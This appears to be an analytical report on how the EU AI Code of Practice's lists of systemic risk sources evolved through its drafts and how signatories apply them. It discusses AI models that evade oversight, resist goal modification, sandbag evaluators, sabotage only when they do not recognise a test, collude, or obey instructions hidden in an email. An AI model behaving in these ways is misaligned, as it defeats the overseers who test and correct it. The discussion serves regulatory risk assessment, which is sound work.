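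The point about measurement is fair, and it also applies to parts of the source list, since there was no accepted test for "power-seeking" in March 2025. The claims about how remote the dangers were depended on the models of the time, which are now long out of date. Waiting for a settled method also has a drawback that Hugging Face did not discuss, since companies have less reason to develop tests for a risk that nobody requires them to assess.

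Hugging Face asked the Chairs to at least move the three risks to Appendix 1.2 until the Code's first review, two years later. It wanted them there because it expected most providers not to assess the risks in that appendix. Civil society groups expected the same, which is why they wanted risks moved out of it. If the Chairs had agreed to Hugging Face's request and changed nothing else, cyber offence would have been the only risk that every signatory had to assess, and most of the propensities on the list of sources would have been in the same position as discriminatory bias.

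## July 2025: capabilities and propensities in the final Code, and their use since

The final Code of 10 July 2025 lists fourteen capabilities and ten propensities as potential sources of systemic risk, one more of each than the third draft. Only the capability to infringe fundamental rights is entirely new. The other addition came from splitting an old entry in two. The Chairs made bigger changes to what signatories do with the list.

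### The fourteen capabilities

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) lists the capabilities in Appendix 1.3.1. The middle column below compares each with the third draft.

| Final entry | Since March 2025 | Earlier history |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Kept | In every draft |
| CBRN and other weapon capabilities | Kept | In every draft |
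| Capabilities that could seriously and persistently infringe fundamental rights | New | None |
| Manipulate, persuade, or deceive | Kept | Deception present in November, absent in December, back in March |
| Operate autonomously | Reworded from "autonomy" | In every draft |
| Adaptively learn new tasks | Kept | In every draft |
| Long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising | Kept | In every draft |
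| Self-reasoning, including knowing when it is in a test | Kept | "Situational awareness" in November; no mention of tests in December |
| Evade human oversight | Kept | New in March |
| Self-replicate, self-improve, or modify its own implementation environment | Kept | In every draft, with changes |
| Automate AI research and development | Reworded | A type of risk in November, a capability from December |
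| Process multiple modalities | Kept | In the third category until March |
| Use tools, including "computer use" | Reworded; now mentions hardware | New in March |
| Control physical systems | Kept | New in March |

Most entries describe something a model does, such as planning or using tools, but the new one describes only the harm, so a provider has to work out which abilities could lead to it. One such ability might be identifying who wrote a few anonymous posts, which a government could use for years to find its critics. The harm has to be both "persistent and serious". A strict reading might exclude a single leak of millions of medical records, although a lawyer could argue that the consequences persist.

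The entry looks like a response to the dispute over fundamental rights in March, but the final chapter, unlike the drafts, has no notes on changes. The critics got less than they wanted, because the number of compulsory risks stayed at four. But the entry does weaken one argument for leaving rights out. A provider can no longer say that threats to rights come only from bias or careless use, because the Code now also names capabilities as a source. The provider could still argue that the capability in question is not specific to the most advanced models.

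Deception stays on the list as a capability, although the glossary still defines it as behaviour. That definition suits a capability poorly, because a model that has never misled anyone might still be very good at it if told to.

A model's ability to recognise tests affects how far its provider can trust test results for everything else on the list. Suppose a model sabotages one in every 1,000 tasks that it takes for real work, but none that it recognises as tests, and its provider runs 10,000 tests. If the model recognises none of them, the provider should expect to see about ten acts of sabotage. If it recognises 90 per cent, only the other 1,000 tests can reveal sabotage. The provider should then expect to see one act, and the chance of seeing none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

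The inclusion of evading oversight in this list also matters more than it did in March, when the third draft named it a second time in the description of loss of control, one of the four compulsory risks. The final description leaves it out and adds power-seeking. The omission probably has little practical effect, since the description still mentions deception, which the glossary extends to evading oversight.

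Two of the rewordings are minor. "Operate autonomously" clarifies that the entry concerns the model's ability, not how much freedom a provider gives it. The entry on tool use now includes "hardware or software that is not part of the model itself", so a model that runs a laboratory robot has both this capability and the capability to control physical systems.

### The ten propensities

| Final entry | Since March 2025 | Earlier history |
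|---|---|---|
| Misalignment with human intent | Split | One entry with values in every draft |
| Misalignment with human values, such as disregard for fundamental rights | Split; example added | One entry with intent in every draft |
| Tendency to deploy capabilities in harmful ways | Kept | "Tendency to deceive" until March |
| Tendency to "hallucinate", to produce misinformation, or to obscure sources of information | Widened | "Confabulation" in November |
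| Discriminatory bias | Kept | "Bias" in November |
| Lack of performance reliability | Kept | Included security until March |
| Lawlessness | Kept | New in December |
| "Goal-pursuing", harmful resistance to goal modification, or "power-seeking" | Kept | "Harmful" added in March |
| "Colluding" with other AI models or systems | Kept | In every draft |
| Mis-coordination or conflict with other AI models or systems | Kept | New in December |

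The Chairs had changed the conjunction between "intent" and "values" in every draft. Two separate entries are best because the two faults need different tests. An agent that deletes a customer's archive when told to tidy it departs from human intent, while one that writes a convincing letter for a fraudster follows its user's intent but departs from human values. A provider can test for the first fault by comparing instructions with results. Testing for the second requires a view on whose values count, and the new example helps because the EU has a written Charter of Fundamental Rights to check against.

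The matching entry in the earlier drafts covered only invented facts, but the final Code's entry on hallucination also covers misinformation and the obscuring of sources. A model can produce misinformation without inventing anything, by repeating a false rumour from its training data. It obscures its sources when it presents a newspaper's findings as general knowledge, which leaves readers unable to check them. This fault depends partly on product design, since a provider can choose whether its chatbot shows links. The wider entry still gives providers something to look for when they consider risks to democratic debate.

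The Chairs kept "harmful" in front of resistance to goal modification, but the word is missing from the description of loss of control, which includes plain "resistance to goal modification" among the things the risk may emerge from. That description also keeps misalignment with intent "or" values as a single item. Apparently the Chairs did not carry the edits over. The qualifier also raises the question of who decides what is harmful. If a model resisted retraining because the new goal was to help its owner defraud pensioners, many people would call that resistance good. A safety researcher might still call it harmful, because a model that can refuse correction for good reasons can also refuse it for mistaken ones.

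### The missing sentence on beneficial uses

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* noted that many capabilities have beneficial uses and do not necessarily mean that a model poses systemic risk. The final appendix omits this statement. In March the Chairs had marked it for a future recital, but the final recitals omit it too.

Recital (f) comes closest to the old sentence. In it, signatories recognise that advancing safety includes finding targeted methods that reduce a risk "while maintaining beneficial capabilities", such as lowering biosecurity risks without unduly weakening a model's biomedical abilities. This concerns what a provider does to its model after finding a problem, whereas the old sentence was about how to interpret the finding. A company whose model is good at virology could cite recital (f) to defend blocking a narrow set of answers instead of the whole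 subject, but not to argue that the ability is harmless.

Dropping the old sentence changes little, because the opening line of Appendix 1.3 calls the entries "non-exhaustive, potential systemic risk sources", and "potential" conveys much the same meaning. The cut also removed wording that a provider could have misread as an exemption. Because the list is "non-exhaustive", a provider that finds a worrying ability outside it cannot ignore that ability just because the Chairs left it out.

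### How a signatory uses the list

In the second draft, signatories considered the sources during risk analysis, after they had identified the risks. The third draft moved the list forward to risk identification, and the final Code keeps it there. Measure 2.1 sets out the procedure:

1. The signatory compiles a list of risks that its model could pose and that could be systemic. It starts from the five broad types and draws on the Code's examples, which include major accidents, privacy, non-discrimination, democratic processes and concentration of power. It also takes account of past incidents, similar models and information from the AI Office.
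2. It analyses relevant characteristics of each risk, such as its nature and its sources. This is where Appendix 1.3 comes in.
3. It uses that analysis to identify which of the risks are systemic and stem from its model.
4. It adds the four specified risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

The provider from the earlier example, whose model marks down job applications written in a regional dialect, has to take non-discrimination into account in step 1 because it is among the examples. In step 2, the provider finds both discriminatory bias and the number of people using the model among the sources. It also notes that the risk grows with the model's reach, which is one of the characteristics in the appendix on the nature of risks. But that appendix still makes being specific to high-impact capabilities an essential characteristic, so the provider can point out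 that smaller models have the same fault and drop discrimination in step 3.

The order of the steps is still an improvement for anyone worried about bias, because the provider now considers the sources before choosing its risks, instead of mainly afterwards. In its Model Report, which explains to the AI Office how it assessed a model, the provider must also describe how it identified risks of these types, and the Office can question the reasoning. If the provider identifies discrimination as a systemic risk, it must set criteria for how much of that risk is acceptable.

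It is less clear how closely a signatory has to follow the 24 entries. Measure 2.1 drops the words "at least", which made the list a minimum in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and mentions sources only as an example of relevant characteristics, so a provider might feel free to skip some. But the glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum set and applies its definitions to all grammatical variations of a term. Both lists now begin with "include", which neither did in March. The most natural reading is that the entries are the least a signatory should understand by "capabilities" and "propensities", although no measure obliges it to test for every one.

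Step 4 applies regardless of what is on the list, so a provider that finds no sign of weapons knowledge in its model must still assess CBRN risk. The Chairs wrote that they had chosen the four risks in light of the appendices on types, nature and sources, so in effect they had already done steps 1 to 3 for the signatories.

Most of the capabilities, and several of the propensities, relate to one of the four specified risks, yet oddly, the measure that calls for an analysis of sources applies to the *other* risks. For the four, a signatory goes straight to writing scenarios under Measure 2.2, which no longer says that a scenario must include sources. The AI Office could argue that Appendix 1.3 is meant for all of risk identification, including scenarios. A competent provider would also be unlikely to write a scenario about hackers without considering what its model can do. But the final Code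 leaves open to interpretation whether scenarios must include sources, which the third draft explicitly required.

### Capabilities count for more in the risk tiers

After identifying and analysing a risk, a signatory decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each specified risk, Measure 4.1 requires the signatory to decide this using measurable tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities". The tiers may also include propensities, risk estimates or other measures. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. For other risks, the signatory can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

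In March, one of the Chairs' examples of a tier for loss of control was a model that poisons the training data of its successors. A signatory using that tier today would also have to specify the capability a model needs to reach it, such as being able to poison the data without the developer's usual checks catching it. A capability is easier to test for than a propensity, and requiring one is cautious, since a model that cannot sabotage its successors won't do so whatever its inclinations. But once most advanced models are capable of such sabotage, the tier no longer separates those that tend towards it from those that don't. The argument for releasing a model then has to rest on its propensities and the safeguards around it, and the Code does not similarly require signatories to define a threshold for a propensity.

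For Larch and Quarry, the two invented companies whose models each find 40 of 100 flaws, the final rules come close to the mixture of methods that the second draft permitted but did not require. If both companies set a tier at 30 flaws, both models have reached it. Each company then models how an attack could happen and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. Larch can count its identity checks as a safeguard, because Measure 5.1 lists limiting access to vetted users as an example. Quarry has no such checks, so it has to find another way to make the risk acceptable.

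The Code also requires both to leave a safety margin that allows for changes in "systemic risk sources", such as capabilities that improve after the assessment. If a better way of prompting Larch's model might raise its score from 40 to 55, the company cannot base its decision on 40 alone.

### The categories elsewhere in the Code

Capabilities, propensities and affordances recur throughout the chapter, usually without any reference to the lists in Appendix 1.3.

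| Part of the Code | What signatories do there | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 1.3 | Decide whether to review their safety framework early | Capabilities, propensities |
| Measure 3.2 | Test the model | All three, and effects |
| Measure 3.5 | Monitor the model after release | All three, and effects |
| Measure 7.1 | Describe the model to the AI Office | All three |
| Measure 7.6 | Decide whether to update the Model Report | All three |
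| Appendix 2.2 | Show that a model is "similarly safe or safer" | All three, with architecture and safeguards |
| Appendix 3.2 | Draw out what the model can do in tests | All three, and effects |

Measure 3.2 joins the categories with "and/or", so a signatory could argue that testing capabilities alone is enough for a given risk, provided its methods are appropriate for that risk. This would be hard to defend for loss of control, because the Code's description of that risk refers to misalignment and power-seeking.

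The Code uses "model elicitation" to mean drawing out a model's abilities. Signatories must at least match the conditions in which they expect customers to use the model, and the skill of the people likely to misuse it. Quarry therefore has to test its model with a command line and internet access, because its customers get both, and try as hard as a capable criminal would. One method the appendix suggests is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on selected examples. This works well for a capability, because a little training can bring out a skill that simple prompts miss. It is weaker evidence of a propensity, because a model that deceives people after training on examples of deception may have had no such tendency before.

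Appendix 3.2 also requires methods that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators, for example by sandbagging. Under the second draft, signatories only had to "strive" for such methods.

**Similarly safe models.** A signatory can save a good deal of work if a new model is no riskier than one already assessed, or one on the market before the Code appeared. The test has three conditions, and Samwald and colleagues apply it to each systemic risk separately:

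- The signatory foresees no materially different way for the risk to occur.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- There are no known differences in capabilities, propensities, affordances, architecture or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk materially.

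A model that passes for a given risk needs no outside evaluation for that risk. A model that passes for every identified risk is also exempt from the report updates required every six months for a signatory's most capable models.

Suppose Quarry releases a cheaper model with the same test scores as its old one, but lets it run for days without supervision. The new model would pass on its scores but fail the third condition, because an affordance has changed in a way that could make attacks easier. The test is weaker on propensities. Benchmarks mostly measure how well a model performs, so a greater tendency to deceive would count only if it were a "known" difference, and a company that doesn't look for such differences won't know about them. The Code partly guards against this by requiring a wide margin for missing information.

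**Reviews and updates.** Signatories review their safety frameworks every twelve months, or sooner if they have reason to think a framework no longer works, for example because a model's capabilities or propensities have materially changed. That example doesn't mention affordances, but the rule on Model Reports includes access to additional tools as a reason for an update. If Quarry deliberately gives a model new tools and this undermines its case for calling the risk acceptable, it has to repeat the full assessment and update the report before customers get the new version.

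### Signatures and supervision

The Commission and the AI Board assessed the Code as adequate on 1 August 2025. The Commission named the first 26 signatories the same day, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). They included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta had already announced that it would not sign. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) reported 29 signatories by February 2026, including Anthropic.

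Many signatories will never use the list, because it applies only to models with systemic risk. If the Chairs were right that the safety chapter would cover only 5 to 15 providers, at least 14 of the 29 signatories have no such model. A provider that has one but has not signed the Code can use a different list, though Article 55 of the Act still requires it to assess the sources of systemic risk.

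The exact wording of the appendix matters more for signatories, because the European Commission (2025) said it would focus its enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code. A dispute with the AI Office about discrimination, for example, would probably begin with whether the company had followed Measure 2.1. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to back up its side of such a dispute by requesting information, obtaining access to a model or having it recalled. The Future of Life Institute's overview describes these powers.

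The AI Office does not appear to have amended Appendix 1.3 or published an interpretation of individual entries. It could influence how companies read them without an amendment, because under recital (i) signatories interpret the chapter in line with any guidance from the Office. They also resolve doubts about Appendix 1 in good faith by reference to the Act's definitions of risk and systemic risk. The Office can discuss the entries regularly with signatories in a taskforce that it set up in February 2026 and chairs. The taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, dealt with the safety and copyright chapters, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

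Changing the list itself would take longer. In March the Chairs recommended reviewing the Code at least every two years, with a faster process for emergencies. The final safety chapter omits that recommendation.

### Evidence of how the list works in practice

Outsiders can see little of how companies use the sources. Signatories send their frameworks and Model Reports to the AI Office, but publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A published summary of a Model Report must describe, in general terms, the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards, but it need not include the analysis of sources.

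A company's framework does not have to mention the list either. Measure 1.1 requires it to contain the risk tiers, the safeguards for each tier, and estimates of when future models will exceed the tiers already reached. A framework based only on capability thresholds can meet those requirements without naming any propensity. If a published framework omits "lawlessness" or "mis-coordination", that is therefore weak evidence that the company ignores them, because discussion of them belongs in the confidential report.

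METR (2025) is a public sample framework for an imaginary developer, based on the final chapter. METR updated it on 13 August 2025, about five weeks after the Code appeared. Like the Code, it covers risk identification, risk analysis and risk acceptance in that order. But it addresses "potential catastrophic risks", a narrower scope than the Code's five types of risk, so discriminatory bias and obscured sources are less relevant to it. METR warns that the sample may not fully comply with the Code and is not its idea of a perfect framework. Any company can copy the text freely, so it may influence real frameworks, but it is not evidence of what signatories do.

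Researchers have used the list to check what AI tests cover. *Bench-2-CoP* used a language model to judge which capability or propensity, if any, each of 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks tested. People labelled a sample of 597 questions to check this method. On average, 61.6 per cent of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate and 31.2 per cent concerned unreliable performance. None of the questions tested the ability to evade oversight, to self-replicate or to develop AI autonomously.

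The study appeared in August 2025 but used the third draft's thirteen capabilities and nine propensities, so it does not cover the new entry on fundamental rights. Some of its descriptions also differ from the Code's. For example, the study defines lawlessness as a tendency to suggest or facilitate illegal acts, while the Code defines it by the model's own conduct, so an agent that threatens debtors with prison fits the Code's definition better than the study's.

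The choice of benchmarks explains much of the result. Two of the six, MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects) and BBQ (a test of social bias), supply 89 per cent of the questions. The researchers left out coding benchmarks, and their final six do not include SecureBio, a test they found in use at OpenAI and Anthropic. Exam questions are also a poor way to find out whether a model would escape from its monitors, because that requires giving the model a task and observing what it does.

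The zeros therefore show that a provider could not cover the Code's list with popular question sets, though AI companies may still test for these abilities in other ways. This is a warning for anyone hoping to use such scores to prove that a new model is "similarly safe". The Code requires benchmarks relevant to the risk, and a full assessment must also include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

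## The third category: from "socio-technical context" to "other systemic risk sources"

In every version of the Code, the Chairs included a third category of systemic risk sources, after capabilities and propensities. It covers factors that a benchmark cannot show, such as how many people use a model, which tools it has access to and how easily someone could steal it. The Chairs gave the category a new heading each time, but it ended up about as broad as it had been at the start, even though the final heading is the most open-ended. They made most of the changes to its contents in March 2025, four months before that heading appeared.

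| Version | Heading | What the definition names | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Model affordances and socio-technical context | Inputs, configurations and contextual elements | 12 |
| December 2024 | Model affordances and deployment context | The same | 13 |
| March 2025 | Model affordances and contextual factors | Model properties, configurations and the market context | 13 |
| July 2025 | Model affordances and other systemic risk sources | The same, in a different order | 13 |

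"Socio-technical" means that a technology's effects depend partly on the people and institutions around it. "Deployment" means putting a model to use.

In the November and December drafts, the definition of this category began with a catch-all, "factors beyond model capabilities and propensities". It also gave these factors a lesser role, since they "may influence" systemic risk, whereas capabilities and propensities "may cause" it. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* introduced each of the other two lists with a commitment to consider the listed sources, but did not do so for this one. In March the Chairs removed both the catch-all and the difference in wording, and all three categories have since been "potential" sources.

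### The four lists

| Subject | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Tools | Adds computing power and physical systems | Same | Same |
| Scalability | A capability | A capability | Listed here | Same |
| Modalities | Listed here | Same | A capability | A capability |
| Release and distribution | Listed | Same | Same | Same |
| Human oversight | "Human oversight" | "Level of" oversight | Same | Same |
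| Guardrails | Potential to remove them | Same | Vulnerability to adversarial removal | Same |
| Theft or leak of the model | Exfiltration | Same | Vulnerability to exfiltration | Same |
| Infrastructure security | None | None | Lack of it | Lack of "appropriate" security |
| Users | Number of businesses and end-users | Same | Adds end-users of products built on the model | Same |
| Attackers and defenders | Offence-defence balance | Same | Same | Same |
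| Vulnerable surroundings | Societal vulnerability or adaptation | Societal and environmental vulnerability | Vulnerability of the specific environment | Same |
| Explainability or transparency | Lack of it | Same | Same | Lack of "appropriate" explainability |
| Technology readiness | Listed | Same | None | None |
| Feedback loops | Listed | None | None | None |
| Interactions with other AI | None | Listed | Same | Same |
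| Model limitations | None | Listed | None | None |
| Unsuitable use | None | None | "Inadequate use" | "Inappropriate use" |

In the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, feedback loops appear below the list without a bullet point, probably a formatting slip, so the list appears to have eleven entries instead of twelve. "Release and distribution strategies" is the only entry whose wording never changed. Between March and July, the Chairs neither added nor removed entries.

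### Entries that moved between lists

**Scalability** was a capability in the first two drafts. When the Chairs moved it in March, they added three examples: handling large volumes of data, producing answers quickly and running in parallel. Suppose the model sold by Quarry, the invented company with few checks on its customers, needs six hours to search one program for flaws. One copy would take 25 days to search 100 programs, which might give the software makers time to notice and respond, but 100 copies would finish in six hours. The model's test score is the same either way, so a provider that looked only at capabilities would miss this difference in speed. The entry overlaps with the one on access to computing power, which also gives speed as its example.

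**Modalities** moved in the opposite direction in the same draft. The word "inputs" also disappeared from the definition, perhaps because modalities were the main inputs on the list. The new entry covers what a model can process, which is easier to test, but unlike the old one, it doesn't cover which modalities the provider chooses to enable. A company might train a model to speak but release it as text only. If it later enabled the voice, fraudsters could use the model to phone people, even though its capabilities had not changed. The third category still covers this choice as a "model configuration", but no entry mentions it. The change probably has little effect on testing, because Measure 3.2 of the final Code requires evaluations in the modalities relevant to the risk.

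**Access to tools** stayed in the third category when the Chairs made skill at using tools a capability. In December, they had already extended the entry to cover computing power and physical systems, including critical infrastructure. Separating skill from access is useful because a provider can cut off a model's internet connection in minutes but cannot easily remove its ability to use a browser.

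Of the entries that moved, security matches its earlier version least closely. Until December, "lack of reliability and security" was a propensity. In March the Chairs kept reliability there and added "lack of infrastructure security" to the third category. Infrastructure security protects the computers that hold the model, while the old entry could also cover how well the model itself withstands attack. The entry on guardrails covers part of that, but perhaps not all. For example, an email assistant might obey instructions hidden in a message and forward a client's files to a stranger. Nobody has stolen the model or broken into its provider's servers, and it is debatable whether anyone has removed a guardrail. The AI Office could treat the fault as a lack of performance reliability, but a provider would have identified it as a risk source more easily from the old wording.

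### Entries that came and went

Only the first draft, in November, listed feedback loops "in the use of data, model, and inferences" (inferences are a model's outputs) as a source. A bank that uses a model to decide on loans may create one. Applicants whom the model rejects can't show that they would have repaid, so the bank's records seem to confirm the model's decisions, and the next version is trained on those records. The first draft also mentioned feedback loops in its section on the nature of risks, and the Chairs removed both mentions in December. The final taxonomy has no direct replacement, but Measure 7.1 covers one kind of loop by requiring a provider to describe how its model is used in developing other models.

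Technology readiness, meaning how mature a technology is for a given application, appeared in two drafts. "Model limitations, inadequacies, or potential failures" appeared in one and overlapped with the propensity to be unreliable. In March the Chairs dropped both and added "inadequate use of model", such as using it for applications that do not match its capabilities or propensities.

The new entry covers much of what the two old ones did, since a model that is not ready to diagnose patients causes harm only if someone uses it for that. It also slightly addresses Hugging Face's complaint about handling risks at the level of the model alone, without regard to context. But it shifts attention from the technology to whoever uses it. If a company advertised its model as a doctor and a hospital relied on that claim, the company could try to blame the hospital. The final glossary makes this harder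 by defining "use" to include use by the signatory itself, though it does not mention advertising.

In July the Chairs changed "inadequate" to "inappropriate", but "unsuitable" would have been a safer word. Their glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, and extends its definitions to grammatical variations. If "inappropriate" counts as a variation, it covers any use of a model that does not help assess or mitigate systemic risk, including harmless uses such as writing a wedding speech. The example in brackets shows that the Chairs did not mean this.

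The same definition works well for the two entries to which the drafters added "appropriate". Nobody can fully explain how a large model reaches its answers, so the March entry, "lack of model explainability or transparency", applied to every advanced model and did not help distinguish between them. With the added word, a provider has to ask whether it understands the model well enough for the risk in question.

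The December draft added interactions with other AI models or systems to the list, and they stayed in every later version. For example, a bank's fraud detector might block payments that look unusual, while an employer's payroll agent resends any payment that fails. Each repeated attempt looks more unusual than the last, so the detector blocks more of them, and thousands of people do not get their wages. The systems are not colluding and each does what its owner intended, so a search for bad propensities could easily miss the fault. In March the Chairs gave "possible chain reactions of incidents or malfunctioning" as a reason for larger signatories to share their testing tools. Measure 5.1 of the final Code lists possible safeguards, including ways to identify AI agents and monitor incidents among them.

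*Regulating AI Agents* links adaptive learning, coordination failures and collusion to the governance of agents. All three sources are on the other two lists. But agents also need tools to act and often interact with other systems, so the third category matters at least as much for them.

### Smaller changes of wording

The November list included "human oversight", which implied that oversight itself was a source of risk. The December draft corrected this by adding "level of". "Model exfiltration" became "vulnerability to model exfiltration", a condition that a provider can assess before any exfiltration happens. This change also settled whether model theft was a risk or a source of risk, which the first draft had left unclear. The glossary's definition of exfiltration includes a model transferring its own weights out of secure storage, although the entry gives only leaks and theft as examples.

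The word "adversarial" in the entry on guardrails usefully draws attention to deliberate attacks but leaves out accidents. For example, a hospital that retrains a model on its own records might unintentionally weaken the model's safeguards, which would help anyone who later asked it for something dangerous.

The Chairs removed "adaptation" in December and added the environment. The original entry had prompted providers to consider how society might adjust, for example by training hospital staff to recognise fake calls. A provider can still consider this under the offence-defence balance, which is how far new technology favours attackers over defenders.

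### Did the category widen?

The July heading, "other systemic risk sources", could include anything, and the Chairs also described the sources as "non-exhaustive" in the opening line of the appendix. Both ideas were already in the first draft. Sub-Measure 9.2 told providers to map "other sources of risk" alongside capabilities and propensities, a recital called the whole taxonomy non-exhaustive, and the definition covered everything that was not a capability or a propensity. The Chairs narrowed the definition in March, and the July heading made the category broad again.

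The March draft added the phrase "model properties" to the definition. This described the category's existing contents better but did not admit a new kind of entry. Modalities, explainability and the ease of removing guardrails are all properties of a model, and all three were already on the November list.

Apart from moves between lists, the Chairs added only two subjects to this category and removed two. Nine of the original twelve entries survive in some form. Of the other three, the Chairs moved modalities to the capabilities list and dropped feedback loops and technology readiness. The final list has four additions, but only interactions and inappropriate use are new subjects. Scalability came from the capabilities list, and infrastructure security partly replaced an entry on the propensities list.

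The balance between entries about the model and entries about its surroundings also changed little. By a rough count, five of the November entries concerned the world outside the model and its configuration: users, attackers and defenders, societal vulnerability, technology readiness, and feedback loops. Five of the final entries do too, with interactions and inappropriate use replacing technology readiness and feedback loops.

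Some entries became broader. Access now extends to power stations and other physical systems, vulnerability includes ecosystems, and the number of users includes people who may not know which model underlies the product they use. These changes came in December and March, so they did not result from the July heading.

The wording on context may be narrower than before. The earlier phrase, "contextual elements", had no stated limit. Since March, the definition has referred to the context in which a model is "made available on the market", whereas Article 55 of the Act covers risks from a model's development, placing on the market and use. A provider could argue that the definition leaves out what happens inside the company before release, or what customers do much later.

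This argument would fail for most of the entries. If a company lets an unreleased model run its research computers, the model's access to computing power is a configuration, so the definition covers it without any reference to the market. The entries on interactions and inappropriate use are about what happens after release. The narrower wording could matter for an unlisted source, such as a feedback loop, but the provider would still have to explain why "non-exhaustive" and "other systemic risk sources" did not cover it.

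### Context in the recitals

The recitals also dealt with context, because the Code regulates models but people mostly encounter them inside products. Under the November recital on context, providers that also ran their own AI systems would take those systems into account.

In the final chapter by Samwald and colleagues, recital (b), "Principle of Contextual Risk Assessment and Mitigation", describes only technical context and does not mention users, attackers or society. An assessment should include, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, the architecture of the surrounding system, other software into which the model may be integrated, and the computing resources available when it runs. The sentence about providers' own systems is also gone, although Measure 3.5 still requires signatories to monitor their models in systems that they provide or deploy themselves.

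Recital (b) is broader in one respect than the version in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In March the Chairs said that these technical factors mattered to a model's "capabilities and safeguards", but in July they changed this to its "effects", which can be much harder to predict from the model alone. For example, the same model might save time in a travel agency but delay ambulances in an emergency call centre.

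The appendix should count for more than recital (b) in deciding what "context" means in the appendix, because its text is more specific. The final version explicitly names users, attackers and vulnerable environments. Recital (b) might suggest that "context" means software and computing power, but that reading does not fit items such as an attacker's motivation.

### Why the label matters

The ordinary sense of "affordance" covers access to a web browser, but not ten million users, a gang's wish to extort money from hospitals or a town's dependence on one old water plant.

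Elsewhere in the Code, the Chairs generally used "affordances" in this narrow sense. In March they told signatories to choose points during development for reassessing a model, such as before giving more people access to it or giving it "more affordances such as network, internet, or hardware access". In Measure 1.2 of the final Code, "user access" and "affordances" are again separate triggers for testing. The glossary also describes elicitation as technical work to "enhance" a model's affordances, among other things. That description fits tools such as a browser, which testers can give a model, but not the motivation of its attackers.

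The distinction matters in practice because many duties refer to affordances rather than to sources in general. Under Measure 3.5, for example, signatories monitor a released model's capabilities, propensities, affordances and effects. The number of users does not clearly fall under any of these, although a provider could hardly estimate the model's effects without it.

The consequences could be larger when a provider wants to show that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an old one. Suppose Quarry's old model had 50,000 users, and it now puts a nearly identical model on ten million phones. One condition of the test covers, among other things, known differences in affordances. If "affordances" means the whole third category, Quarry has to consider the 200-fold increase in users. If it means only what the model's setup allows, the increase does not count under that condition. Quarry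 could then skip some of the work, unless the larger audience created a materially different way for the risk to occur. This would be a serious omission for harmful manipulation, because that risk depends on how many people a model can reach.

This problem doesn't arise in rules that use the wider term "systemic risk sources". The safety margin in Measure 4.1, for example, has to allow for changes in those sources, so it has to allow for rapid growth in users.

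The final heading is better than the earlier ones because it makes clear that the list contains both affordances and other things, and it covers explainability, which is neither an affordance nor part of the context. But the Chairs did not mark which entries are affordances. They also left the phrase "model affordances, and contextual factors" from the March draft in the opening line of Appendix 1.3, so the final text describes the category in two ways.

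### What a provider can control or observe

A provider's influence over these sources depends heavily on whether it runs the model on its own servers or publishes the weights.

| Final entry | Model on the provider's servers | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Access to tools, computing power and physical systems | Controls it in its own products, and partly in customers' | No control |
| Scalability | Controls it through prices and usage limits | No control |
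| Release and distribution | Controls it | Cannot undo the release |
| Human oversight | Controls it in its own products | Can set licence terms or advise |
| Removal of guardrails | Can make it harder and watch for attempts | Can make it harder only before release |
| Theft of the model | Can make it harder | No longer relevant |
| Infrastructure security | Controls much of it | No longer protects these weights |
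| Explainability or transparency | Partial control, within the limits of the science | The same, but outsiders can study the model too |
| Number of users | Counts its direct customers | Counts downloads at best |
| Interactions with other AI | Sees its own model's side | Sees very little |
| Inappropriate use | Sees some of it and can block it | Can forbid it but rarely sees it |
| Attackers and defenders | Estimates from outside evidence | The same |
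| Vulnerable surroundings | Estimates from outside evidence | The same |

A provider that hosts its own model has at least some control over eight of the thirteen entries. It mainly observes three others: users, interactions and inappropriate use. It can neither control nor directly observe the remaining two, except for the attacks it detects.

Many of a provider's safeguards work by changing the risk sources it controls, such as by strengthening weak security. Measure 5.1 of the final Code also suggests vetting users and widening access gradually as the provider learns more. Restricting who can use a model is often easier than training a dangerous skill out of it. A provider that publishes the weights gives up most of these options. Because public weights no longer need protection from theft, the security duties in Commitment 6 end when the provider publishes them.

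The Code suggests other sources of information for the entries that a provider cannot observe directly. Measure 3.1 mentions incident databases, interviews with experts and consultations with members of the public, including vulnerable groups. Measure 3.5 adds monitoring of known malware and public forums. A provider could use these methods to learn that criminals are discussing its model. This would help it explain its estimate of how many criminals will act, though the estimate would still be a guess.

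Providers have more difficulty finding out what happens inside customers' products, because the customers have the information and may not want to share it. In March the Chairs dropped a requirement for providers to collect such information through their licences. Instead, providers that knew too little to assess the risks would make their "best efforts" to cooperate with customers. The final Code mentions information-sharing agreements only as a possibility, in recital (e). However, Measure 7.3 requires providers to explain to the AI Office their uncertainties and assumptions about how others will use their models and build them into products.

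User numbers should be the easiest of these facts to obtain. The second draft had required signatories to document how many businesses and end-users their models had. In March the Chairs weakened this duty by removing the measure, in the same draft that broadened the entry. They explained that the Act did not require it and that providers of proprietary models probably kept such records anyway. It is reasonable to assume this of a company that bills its customers each month, but the provider of a model that anyone can download, copy and pass on may have no reliable figure to record.

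## How far submissions and the Chairs explain the changes

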